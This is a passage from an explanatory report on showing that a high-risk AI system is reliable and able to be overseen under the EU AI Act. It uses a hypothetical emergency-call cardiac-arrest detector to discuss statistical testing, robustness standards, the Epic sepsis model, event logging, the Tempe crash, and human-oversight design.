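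The two also rejected a common reading of their work, that no software can be shown to fail less than once in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They had never set such a limit, and thought it absurd to apply one to every system. Meanwhile, reliability requirements had grown faster than the methods for demonstrating them. A reactor proposed for Britain needed a protection system with a failure probability of one in a billion per demand, a hundred times stricter than at the Sizewell B plant two decades earlier. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

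### What breaks the calculation

The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the emergency-call software slowly fills its memory and fails after ten days without a restart. If the provider restarts it every evening during the test, 30,000 calls will succeed without exposing the fault. Or suppose that calls come in groups of ten that always succeed or fail together, because they pass through the same server at the same moment. Then 30,000 calls count as only 3,000 independent trials, and the provider can claim only that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

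Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, used a nuclear plant's safety-protection system as an example and found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. In their alternative, the assessor states how strongly they doubt the assumption, and the calculation gives the most cautious result consistent with that doubt. A test with no failures may then provide very little evidence of reliability. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that assessors need other evidence to rule out explanations for the lack of failures other than reliability, and adds that, surprisingly, a few failures can sometimes help. For the emergency-call system, the provider could deliberately cause some failures to check that its script detects them.

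Distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it meets in use, also invalidates the bound. Imagine that cars begin to place automatic emergency calls in a sound format that makes the software fail once in 100 calls. The test contained no such calls. Once these calls make up 5% of all calls, they cause 100 silent failures a year, five times the number the provider claimed for the whole system. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability is always specific to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

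Under the formula, a changed model is a new system, so the count of failure-free calls restarts at zero. If the provider updates the model every month, no version will handle more than about 16,700 live calls. Even if none of those calls failed, the provider could only claim a failure rate below about 1 in 5,600. The provider can replay old recordings through each new version, but must still argue that replayed calls resemble live ones. It may also be able to show that an update didn't change the part of the software where silent failures arise.

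### Disturbing the inputs

The provider can create bad conditions rather than wait for them, for example by adding traffic noise to a recorded call and comparing the system's results with and without the noise. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out methods of this kind in a draft on neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029-3. The draft defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no real system can do. In practice, ISO (2025) asks the provider to describe the intended domain, list the disturbances and justify a limit for each before the test.

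The provider can score the result in two main ways. The first is to measure how far performance drops. If the system finds 450 of 500 arrests in the original recordings and 425 with noise, its sensitivity has dropped by 5 percentage points. The second is to count how often the output changes between the two versions of each call. This needs no reference labels, so the provider could run it on all 200,000 calls from a year, but it doesn't show whether an unchanged output was correct.

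Under the draft, a system counts as robust to a disturbance if its performance drops by less than the provider's limit. A provider that set a limit of 40 points could therefore call a very fragile system robust, although an assessor who read the justification for that limit might dispute the claim.

The draft also requires tests of meaningful combinations of disturbances. Noise alone might lower the emergency-call system's score by 5 points and a weak connection might lower it by another 5, but the two together could lower it by 25, because the noise covers the words that the weak connection lets through. Testing ten disturbances separately takes ten tests, and testing every pair as well takes another 45.

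Some tests should go beyond the intended domain. The draft gives the example of a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany and tested on Austrian German. An emergency service near the border would want to know the result, even though the test doesn't oblige the provider to support Austrian callers.

Artificial disturbances differ from real ones. People on a noisy street speak louder and more slowly, and adding traffic noise to a quiet recording doesn't reproduce that. Artificial tests also cover only the disturbances someone thought of. The provider should therefore also sort its real test calls by condition and report sensitivity for each, even though there may be only 40 arrests on very bad lines.

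The surrounding equipment needs its own stress tests. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists extreme loads and controlled fault injection, which means deliberately breaking parts of a realistic copy of the system. A provider could send a hundred calls at once, as might happen after a motorway pile-up, or cut the connection to the server in the middle of a call. It would then check whether the dispatcher's screen shows that the analysis has stopped. An afternoon of such tests can reveal a silent failure that might take years to appear in normal use, but it doesn't show how often the connection will fail in practice.

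*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that a claim of robustness is meaningless unless it specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable and against what. It compares two studies that used neural networks to detect disease in medical images. One, on kidney cancer, tested whether deliberate manipulation could cause the network to make errors. The other trained a network to detect tuberculosis on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both studies measured the area under the ROC curve, but neither test would have revealed the problem the other was checking for.

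### Proof over a bounded set of inputs

A provider can't test every possible noisy version of an input, but formal methods can cover every input in a precisely defined set. For example, a toy system might compute a score of 2x − y from two measurements, x and y, and flag a call if the score is above 1. If x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and y between 0.4 and 0.6, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2. This proves that the system will flag every input in that range, without testing any of them individually.

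For a neural network, a program computes such ranges layer by layer. They usually become wider than the true ranges, so the program may fail to prove something that is true. Other methods are more exact but take much longer on large networks.

For the emergency-call system, a proof might show that no change of up to 0.1% in any sound sample, even a deliberate one, can remove the flag from one particular call. The proof doesn't cover a different caller, a barking dog or a dropped second of sound, because these change the recording far more. A proof can also show that the system will always miss a particular arrest. Formal methods are more useful for a machine with a few sensors, because a proof can cover every reading that will occur in practice.

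Statistical methods cover more cases but give less certainty. The draft of part 3 includes methods that steer the search towards rare failures to estimate how likely a random disturbance is to change an output. These methods can find a counterexample, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

### The standards on robustness

The 24029 series has three parts, none of which gives a presumption of conformity:

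| Part | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of existing methods | European technical report since December 2023 |
| 2 | Formal methods | International standard since July 2023 |
| 3 | Statistical methods | International draft; voting closed in 2026 |

CEN/CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023) describes Part 1 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series as background on existing methods, and Part 1 sets no threshold to meet. *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026) lists it as optional for the AI Act. Part 2 is for proving robustness properties (ISO, 2023), but it had not become a European standard when Tamponi and colleagues wrote in November 2025. They also criticise the series for covering only neural networks, which leaves out a credit scorer built from decision trees.

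The European standard is planned as prEN 18229-5. DIN lists the project's start date as 4 August 2026. Part 2 now covers transparency, but DIN still lists that part's January 2027 edition under the old title "Accuracy and robustness".

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a horizontal standard can be both general and clear enough to apply. They propose a common core, with separate standards that list the relevant disturbances for each field and a shared collection of methods that providers can add to. This seems right for the lists of disturbances. Emergency services could agree on a list for call-listening systems that includes speakerphones, crying children and callers who put the phone down to start chest compressions. It is harder to agree on how much performance may drop, because a drop of 5 points matters more where dispatchers rely heavily on the system. The horizontal standard could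 still require every provider to report each disturbance, the limit it set beforehand and the measured drop.

### New sites and the Epic sepsis model

A system can do well at the site where its developers built it and badly elsewhere. The best-known case is a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American company that makes hospital records software, supplied the model to hundreds of hospitals and reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83.

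*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 and 2019, including 2,552 in which patients developed sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its flags were correct. Part of the gap between these results and the developer's probably came from different definitions of sepsis, which is a reason to test a system against the definition the new site uses.

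Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. This may well help, but a good result at one hospital is now weaker evidence of how the model will perform at another, because each hospital has a different version.

Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined when the original version of the sepsis model at Michigan gave its warnings. The area under the curve was 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to about the level of guessing when they also excluded scores from after doctors had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's accuracy apparently came from data that reflected doctors' own suspicions of sepsis.

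Before an emergency service relies on a call-listening system, it can run the software silently, scoring live calls without showing dispatchers any alerts. Collecting 200 cardiac arrests this way would take about five weeks at a service that handles 2,000 a year, and a year at one that handles 200.

Testing at several sites shows how much results vary between them, and the 3/n calculation applies to sites too. If the provider picks ten emergency services at random and the system meets its limit at all of them, it could still fail at up to 26% of services. This upper bound comes from the exact formula, which is better than the approximation for so few trials. If the provider instead chose the ten itself, perhaps because they had modern equipment, the result is even weaker evidence about the others.

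### Release in stages and safe failure

A staged release limits the harm from problems that no test has found. The provider might start with 3,000 calls in one control room. If none of them produces a silent failure, the silent failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, so the next 30,000 calls should bring at most about 30 such failures. If those calls also go well, the provider can extend the system to the whole service. But a release that begins in March won't include New Year's Eve calls until it is almost complete. Each stage is also useful only if the provider has decided beforehand which results would stop the next one.

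A backup helps when the provider knows which failures it protects against. A second server with the same software takes over if the first loses power, but it will misjudge the same calls. Two different models would be better. If each fails on 1 call in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail on 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of the failures are shared, perhaps because both models were trained on the same recordings, both fail on at least 1 in 1,000. Butler and Finelli warned against simply assuming that separately written programs fail independently, and said that experiments can't confirm it at very high levels of reliability.

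A fail-safe plan also requires a safe state, a condition in which the system does no harm after a fault. This is easy to define for the emergency-call system. The software stops, the screen shows that it has stopped, and the dispatcher carries on as before. A surgical robot can't always stop halfway through a cut, so its provider has to design and test a way for it to finish the cut or withdraw.

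The system has to detect when it needs to enter the safe state. Where robustness depends on handing over to a person, the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 allows the provider to test how well the system detects unusual inputs. Suppose that 1% of calls are too distorted to analyse and the system detects 95% of these. It will treat 100 unusable calls a year as normal, and the dispatcher may take the absence of an alert as reassurance. These are also silent failures, so the system would exceed the limit of 20 a year even if its servers never stopped.

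### Models that vary and suppliers that update

The call summaries for the ambulance crew may come from another company's language model. Such models often choose their words partly at random, so the same call can produce different summaries. Turning off the random choice doesn't always make the summaries identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that a model with this setting gave 80 different answers to the same question sent 1,000 times. The answers differed because the number of other requests the server was handling changed the order of its calculations, and so the rounding. After the lab rewrote those calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical.

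If 2% of the summaries contain a dangerous mistake, the model may always fail on the same 2% of calls, perhaps those in one dialect, or it may fail on any call 2% of the time. The provider could fix the first problem with better data, whereas the second requires a check on every summary. Testing each call once can't distinguish the two, so the provider has to have the model summarize each call several times and report how often the verdict changes between runs, along with the average error rate.

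These repeats don't count as new trials for the 3/n bound, because running 300 calls 100 times each gives 30,000 summaries but still covers only 300 callers. A model can also be consistent but inaccurate, for example if it leaves out the patient's allergy every time.

Updates by the supplier are harder to handle because the provider may not learn of them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a checklist for systems that help choose job applicants, includes questions about how the provider ensures that a supplier discloses its model's performance, and which technical measures and contractual safeguards keep accuracy at an appropriate level. For the emergency-call system, a good contract would specify the exact model version and require the supplier to give several months' notice of any change and keep the old version available until the provider has tested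 the new one.

The provider can also check for unannounced changes by sending the same 200 recorded calls to the model every day. An update that altered 1% of outputs would have about an 87% chance of affecting at least one of these calls. However, some outputs may vary even without an update, so the provider first needs to know how many differ on a day when nothing has changed. Running an open-weight model on its own servers would avoid unannounced changes, because only the provider would update the model. But the provider would have to maintain and secure the servers itself, and might have to give up a more accurate model available only from a supplier.

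## Recording what the system did

Suppose a patient dies after a dispatcher fails to recognise a cardiac arrest. The family, the emergency service and the provider will all want to know what the system did during the call. It may have misjudged clear speech or received sound too poor to analyse. Its server may have stopped, or the dispatcher may have dismissed a correct alert. Finding out which happened requires a record of that call, because the test results describe other calls.

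### What the Act requires

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone may have made a substantial modification (an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose)
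- helping the provider monitor the system after release
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer each to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. If the emergency-call software runs on the emergency service's own servers, the provider may not control any logs. It then needs a contract that gives it access, or it will learn of missed arrests only when the service reports them.

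Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares passers-by with a list of wanted people. The log must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. These records protect people whom the system wrongly matches, because an investigator can look at the image again. The provider doesn't have to log images that produced no match, which would mean keeping the faces of everyone who walked past, so the records are little help in finding wanted people whom the system overlooked.

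Companies can easily mistake this list for a general rule. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance documentation, presents it as the minimum for all high-risk systems. A provider of emergency-call software that followed this documentation would try to log a reference database that the software doesn't have, and might not log the alert threshold.

### Events that should have happened

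The draft standard for Article 12 is prEN 18229-1, which JTC 21 submitted on 28 May 2026 to the national standards bodies for comment. The draft defines an event as a change of state or of "a particular set of circumstances". Its examples include changes in sensor readings, processor use, prediction accuracy and security status. This definition covers almost anything, so the provider still has to choose which events to log. A telephone line, for example, delivers 8,000 sound measurements a second, and each one could count as a change of input.

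The definition also includes an expected change that does not occur, which is the most useful part for the emergency-call system. If the system logged only its alerts, a year's log would have 5,760 entries and omit all 200 missed arrests. The system therefore has to log a score for every call.

Some missing events are easy to detect. If a call has lasted 30 seconds and the software hasn't produced a score, a timer can record the failure. But a server that has lost power can't log anything, so the timer should run on another machine, such as the one that distributes the calls. A missing alert is harder to recognise, because during the call nothing distinguishes a missed cardiac arrest from a broken ankle that the system correctly left unflagged. The provider can add the missed arrest to the log only after it receives the hospital record.

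The draft groups events by the purpose they serve. For the emergency-call system, the groups might include these events:

| Purpose | Possible events |
|---|---|
| Analysing hazardous situations | A call ends without a score; the sound is too distorted to analyse |
| Detecting a possible substantial modification | Someone installs another model version or moves the threshold outside the permitted range |
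| Monitoring after release | A hospital record shows that an unflagged patient was in cardiac arrest |
| Helping the deployer monitor the system | A dispatcher dismisses an alert; the connection to the server fails |

### How much traceability is enough

Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". prEN 18229-1 explains this as being able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and operated within its intended purpose.

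This aim is fairly modest. The emergency-call system can run the approved version on the kind of call it was built for and still miss the cardiac arrest. A log that proved the version and the type of call would fit the definition without explaining the miss. The definition also doesn't mention the emergency service or the patient's family, who may need an explanation more than the authority does.

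The draft sets further requirements that depend on the possible harm. The provider uses a table to find which requirements apply, based on the characteristics of the hazardous situations in its risk assessment. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This applies to missed arrests, which can cause death or brain damage.

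The six-month minimum would then often be too short. Suppose hospitals send the previous year's outcomes each January, and matching them to the calls takes three months. The provider would learn of a cardiac arrest missed in early January only about 15 months later. If it kept logs for only six months, it would already have deleted the log of that call. The rule is sensible, but it requires the provider to estimate, before it has discovered any harm, how long one would stay hidden.

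The November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, also provides for continual reassessment of which events to log, because developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". For example, a provider would not think to log the sound format of emergency calls until cars began to place automatic calls in a new format. Once the provider adds that field, older entries will lack it, so the provider should record the date of each change to the list of fields.

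An assessor can more easily check whether, after each serious incident, the provider wrote down which questions could not be answered from the log and what it changed as a result. It is harder to verify that a provider reassesses its logs "continually".

### The international standard behind the draft

prEN 18229-1 refers to ISO/IEC 24970 in a way that makes some or all of its content part of the European requirements. A provider will therefore probably need both documents. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains the division of labour: the international standard supplies the technical foundation, while the European one connects it to the AI Act and contains the annex needed for a presumption of conformity. ISO and CEN have avoided duplicating each other's work in this way since an agreement in 1991.

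The international draft makes risk the basis for deciding which events to detect and log. It describes a typical log entry as containing a time, a source, a code for the event type, the data and an indication of severity. The technical documentation must justify the criteria for choosing events, the accuracy of the timestamps and any limits due to privacy or storage. These requirements give an assessor something to check, but the provider still decides which events to log.

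Smith reported on 5 June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final draft stage, and Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July. ISO may have published it since, because DIN's project page lists "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" without the usual label for a final draft, though the same page still lists the European version as a final draft. A final draft normally undergoes only editorial changes, so a provider can design its log around this text with little risk.

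The European logging standard is further from completion. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027, about six months before the high-risk rules start to apply to the emergency-call system. EN 18286, the standard on quality management, took three months to go from adoption to legal effect, so even a short delay could leave providers without a cited logging standard when the duty begins.

### One missed arrest, field by field

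The following record describes a hypothetical call in which the system missed a cardiac arrest. For each field, the last column gives a question that nobody could answer reliably without it.

| Field | Entry | Question that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Call number | 118204 | Do the recording, the score and the hospital record belong to the same call? |
| Times | Answered 02:13:07; highest score 02:14:31; ambulance sent 02:16:40 | Could an alert have come early enough to help? |
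| Model version | 3.2.1 | Was this the version that the provider had tested? |
| Input | Pointer to the recording; 6% of the sound lost | Could a person hear the signs of an arrest, and would a newer version flag the call? |
| Highest score | 0.016 | Was this a near miss, or did the system find no sign of an arrest? |
| Alert threshold | 0.020 | Had someone changed the setting? |
| Dispatcher's screen | "Analysing", no alert | Did the dispatcher know whether the system was working? |
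| Dispatcher's actions | Asked about breathing at 02:15:50; sent an ambulance at normal priority; gave no instructions for chest compressions | Did the missing alert make a difference to the patient? |
| Outcome, added later | Heart had stopped before the call | Did the system miss an arrest at all? |

The threshold is easy to overlook because it is a setting rather than an output. Suppose the emergency service had raised it from 0.015 to 0.020 a week earlier, after dispatchers complained about false alarms. A score of 0.016 would have triggered an alert before the change but not after it. If the record omitted the threshold, an investigator would probably blame the model for the missed alert rather than attribute it to a manager's decision to raise the threshold.

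Logged times are useful only if the clocks agree. In another call, the log might show an alert at 02:16:10 and the ambulance's departure order at 02:16:40. If the clocks agreed, the dispatcher had half a minute to act on the alert and send the ambulance at high priority, but if the AI server's clock was a minute slow, the alert came at 02:17:10, after the decision. A standard could require the provider to state the largest possible difference between the clocks and keep it well below the shortest interval that matters.

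What the dispatcher saw can also differ from what the server sent. If the screen froze on the previous call, the server log would contain a correct alert that never appeared. The record should therefore include confirmation from the screen that the alert was displayed, although this doesn't prove that the dispatcher looked at it.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. This claim goes further than Article 12's wording, which expressly requires the identity of the people involved only for biometric systems. The argument is still convincing in practice for the emergency-call system, because a purely technical log would leave out the last three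 fields of the record, and without them nobody could tell whether the system's mistake harmed the patient.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its report in November 2019. Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the AI Act do not govern this case, because it happened outside the EU and six years before the Act. Even in the EU, these articles don't apply directly to cars.

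The investigators used the car's recorded data to reconstruct the last seconds:

| Time before impact | What the data showed |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and other object |
| 1.2 seconds | The system recognised that a collision was imminent and began a one-second pause before reacting |
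| 0.2 seconds | An alarm sounded for the operator |

The system discarded its history of her movements each time it reclassified her, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. If the car had logged only its final actions, the investigators would have seen an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact and might have concluded that the sensors had detected her too late.

The investigators also needed to know why the system paused for one second, which Uber's engineers had designed it to do to prevent sudden reactions to false alarms. A camera inside the car showed that the operator, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking down for much of the trip. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing factor. It would have struggled to weigh the two without records of both the software and the operator.

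### Detail, privacy and harm that appears late

Storage costs are a weak reason to leave details out of a log. If the average emergency call lasts three minutes, a year of recordings at ordinary telephone quality takes up about 290 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. The written records take up far less.

Privacy is a better reason to record less. The recordings contain patients' health data, and often the voices of people who never agreed to be recorded. The GDPR allows organisations to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. A log of every click also lets an employer monitor dispatchers. A dispatcher who expects to be disciplined for ignoring alerts may start to follow all of them, including the false ones.

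The AI log can contain a pointer to a recording that the emergency service already keeps, instead of a second copy. But if the service deletes its recordings after three months, the provider can no longer show whether a person could have heard the arrest, only that the score was 0.016.

It would be hard for the provider to choose which recordings to delete early, because it doesn't know which calls were missed arrests until the hospital outcomes arrive. It could keep all the recordings until then, and afterwards keep only those of the 2,000 arrests and a random 2,000 others for comparison, deleting the remaining 98%. The provider could also keep the short written records, without names or phone numbers, for much longer.

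How much longer records should be kept depends on the harm. EU product liability law generally lets injured people bring claims for up to ten years after a product reached the market. Discrimination can also take years to become visible. An employer whose software rejects a few more women than men each month may have too few applicants to reveal the pattern within six months. A horizontal standard can't set one period for all these cases. It could require the provider to identify which harm in its risk assessment would take longest to appear, estimate how long that would be, and justify deleting records any sooner.

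### From the output to its cause

Logging a score of 0.016 records the model's output but not the reasons for it. The provider could also log the model's internal calculations, but these are millions of numbers that even the model's developers find hard to interpret.

Replaying the call is usually more informative. To do this, the provider needs the recording, the settings and an archived copy of the model version that analysed the call. It can then repeat the analysis and change one condition at a time. If the score rises from 0.016 to 0.045 when an engineer filters out a barking dog, the noise probably contributed to the miss. If the score stays the same, the engineer can test the effect of the caller's accent or the missing 6% of the sound.

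aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, extends the trail back into development. It recommends giving each dataset and each training run a unique identifier, so that an investigator can trace a model version to the data behind it. The provider could then find out whether the training data contained any calls with barking dogs. It couldn't do so for a speech model from another company that doesn't disclose its data.

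### Varying outputs and many steps

Replay is less reliable for the language model that writes the call summaries, because the same call can produce different summaries. The log therefore has to contain the full text the ambulance crew received. It should also contain the exact instructions given to the model and the model's version and settings, including the starting value for random choices if the supplier provides one.

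With these details, the provider can rerun the model on that call to see whether a mistake, such as an omitted allergy, recurs or happened by chance. It can't do so once the supplier withdraws the model.

Systems that act in many steps need a record of each step. Suppose an AI system transcribes the call, looks up the address, checks for earlier calls from the same place and sends a message to the crew, who arrive at number 50 instead of number 15. A log of the final message would show only the wrong address. A log of every step would show that the transcript already contained "fifty" and that the later steps handled it correctly, so the provider should fix the speech recognition, not the address search.

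For this, each entry needs the call number, a step number and a reference to the step that supplied its input. It also needs the answer each outside source returned at the time, because an address database may have changed by the next day. ISO/IEC 24970 requires links between entries where they are needed to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. The standard also counts hand-offs between AI systems as a source of log data.

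Recording each step matters more when a task has many steps. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, about one task in ten goes wrong somewhere. An investigator with only the final output would have to consider all ten steps. Because an AI agent may choose its steps during the task, a standard can't list them in advance, but it can require the system to log every action that affects something outside it, such as sending a message, making a payment or changing a record.

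### Protecting the log

The people who control a log may be embarrassed by what it records. After a death, a provider might want the score to look like a near miss, and an emergency service might want to hide that it had raised the threshold. Passwords and access limits keep outsiders out, but they do little to stop an administrator from changing the records.

A common technique makes later changes detectable:

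1. The software calculates a fingerprint of each entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character.
2. It copies that fingerprint into the next entry before calculating the next fingerprint, so that all the entries form a chain.
3. Once an hour, it sends the latest fingerprint to an organisation that neither the provider nor the emergency service controls.

If someone changes a score in an old entry, the entry's fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the next entry. An administrator could recalculate the whole chain, but the new fingerprints would differ from those held externally. Only changes made before the next hourly transfer could go undetected.

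The chain can't show that an entry was true when it was written, or that the software logged every call. An assessor can find gaps by comparing the log with the telephone exchange's list. If the exchange handled 200,000 calls and the log covers 199,880, someone has to explain the 120 missing calls.

Removing an entry from a tamper-protected log breaks the chain, so a provider with a duty to delete personal data can store the recordings separately and put only their fingerprints in the log. It can then delete a recording and leave the chain intact. Phone numbers need more care, because a computer can calculate the fingerprint of every possible number and find the one that matches. To prevent this, the provider can add a secret random code to each number before calculating its fingerprint, and later delete that code.

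Under ISO/IEC 24970, logging can include checks for tampering, and the provider must document how the system reacts to logging failures, such as a full memory. The right reaction depends on the use. An emergency-call system should keep analysing calls and warn the service, because an alert about a cardiac arrest matters more than the record. A system that identifies people on the street should probably stop, because without a log nobody could later check whom it matched or who confirmed the match.

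## Designing human oversight that can change the outcome

An investigator may find in the log that a dispatcher dismissed a correct alert. The dispatcher may have been careless, but the alert may also have come too late to be useful, or a manager may have complained the day before about the cost of false alarms. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to address such causes before release by designing the system so that people can oversee it effectively.

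### What Article 14 requires of each side

Under Article 14, human oversight must prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. It must suit the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider builds oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both.

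The overseer is the person the deployer assigns to this task, here the dispatcher on the call. The article lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the emergency-call system, the work might divide like this:

| The overseer must be able to | The provider supplies | The emergency service does |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions | Error rates, known weaknesses and a visible warning when the analysis stops | Teaches dispatchers about these before they first use the system |
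| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | An alert that prompts a check instead of announcing a diagnosis | Includes false alerts and missed arrests in the training |
| Interpret the output correctly | The information that about 3 in 10 alerts are true | Explains what to ask the caller after an alert |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to dismiss an alert, and to record an arrest without one | Lets dispatchers do both without asking permission |
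| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop control, and a screen that shows when the system is off | Decides who may stop it, and practises working without it |

The provider has to make these things possible but can't guarantee that they happen. A dispatcher who knows about automation bias may still follow a wrong alert.

A dispatcher must be able to override the emergency-call system by treating an unflagged call as a cardiac arrest, as well as by rejecting an alert. Missed arrests are the system's most dangerous error, and it leaves 200 a year unflagged. A green tick or the words "no arrest detected" would discourage dispatchers from acting on an unflagged call, so the screen should show only that the analysis is running.

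The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. VDE adds that the deployer must suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. However, paragraph 3, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 26*, lets the deployer organise its own resources when it implements the provider's measures. The provider can specify that a trained dispatcher handles every call, but the service decides how many dispatchers work at night. If it let one dispatcher handle two calls at once, the provider's estimate of the remaining risk would no longer hold.

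A provider can't avoid these requirements by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 also bars deployers of remote biometric identification systems from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

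The article doesn't define "separately". *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes two-person checks done in sequence, where one person reviews the other's decision, and in parallel, where neither knows what the other decided. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 1%. If the second always accepts the first's decision, the figure stays at 10%. Parallel review fits "separately" better, although the same blurred photo may still mislead both reviewers.

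The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception covers the fields in which authorities have most reason to search for people by their faces. The rest of Article 14 still applies when the exception is used, so someone must be able to reject a match.

The same rule would do harm in an emergency control room. If each of two reviewers wrongly dismisses 10% of true alerts, requiring both to confirm would miss 19% of the cardiac arrests the system detected. Letting either confirm would miss only 1%, again assuming that their mistakes are independent. Requiring agreement makes sense when the main danger is acting wrongly, as in a police stop, but with cardiac arrests the main danger is failing to act.

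### How the draft standard divides the problem

The draft European standard for Article 14 is prEN 18229-3. DIN published it on 7 August 2026, with comments due by 7 October. DIN also publishes the contents list, whose headings break "effectively overseen" into smaller questions.

The part on risk management starts with identifying risk scenarios, then covers the "reaction timeframe", and then the selection of measures. This order is sensible because the provider works out how harm could occur and how long a person would have to prevent it before choosing a measure. A provider that starts with a stop button may find that nobody could press it in time. Article 14 contains no rule on how quickly an overseer must be able to react, so the heading on reaction timeframe adds something new.

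The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories. Applied to the emergency-call system, they might look like this:

| Category | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review | A doctor compares past calls with hospital records | It comes too late for the patient |
| Alert-triggered intervention | The dispatcher asks about breathing when an alert appears | It doesn't help when the system misses an arrest |
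| Continuous monitoring | A second person listens to every call | It takes a lot of staff time, and attention drops when little goes wrong |

AESIA's (2025) guide to human oversight uses "human in the loop" when a person approves each action and "human on the loop" when a person reviews actions afterwards. Many other writers use "on the loop" for someone who watches a system live and can step in. An assessor who reads that a system has a "human on the loop" should therefore ask whether that person can act before harm occurs.

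For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person approve each action. It also lets the deployer decide how much autonomy the system gets, which is risky if the provider tested only one arrangement. An emergency service that let the software send ambulances by itself would be using it outside its intended purpose, and the provider's evidence would no longer apply.

The draft also has separate headings for four functions that let a person intervene. The definitions may differ in detail, but a provider could implement the functions as follows:

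- **Disregard:** the dispatcher carries on with the call and takes no action on the alert.
- **Override:** the dispatcher replaces the system's answer, for example by recording an arrest in a call that the system left unflagged.
- **Reverse:** the dispatcher undoes something that has already happened, for example by recalling an ambulance.
- **Safe state:** the software stops, the screen shows this, and the dispatcher works without it.

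Reversing a decision is the least dependable of these options. A dispatcher can recall an ambulance but can't recover the six minutes in which another patient needed it. The safe state also needs careful design, so that a dispatcher who wants to stop one faulty analysis can't accidentally switch off the system for the whole control room.

Another heading covers "limitations on residual risk" for cases where the deployer implements the measures. Some limit of this kind is necessary because a provider could otherwise release a weak system, write "dispatchers must check every output" in the instructions, and treat the risk as resolved.

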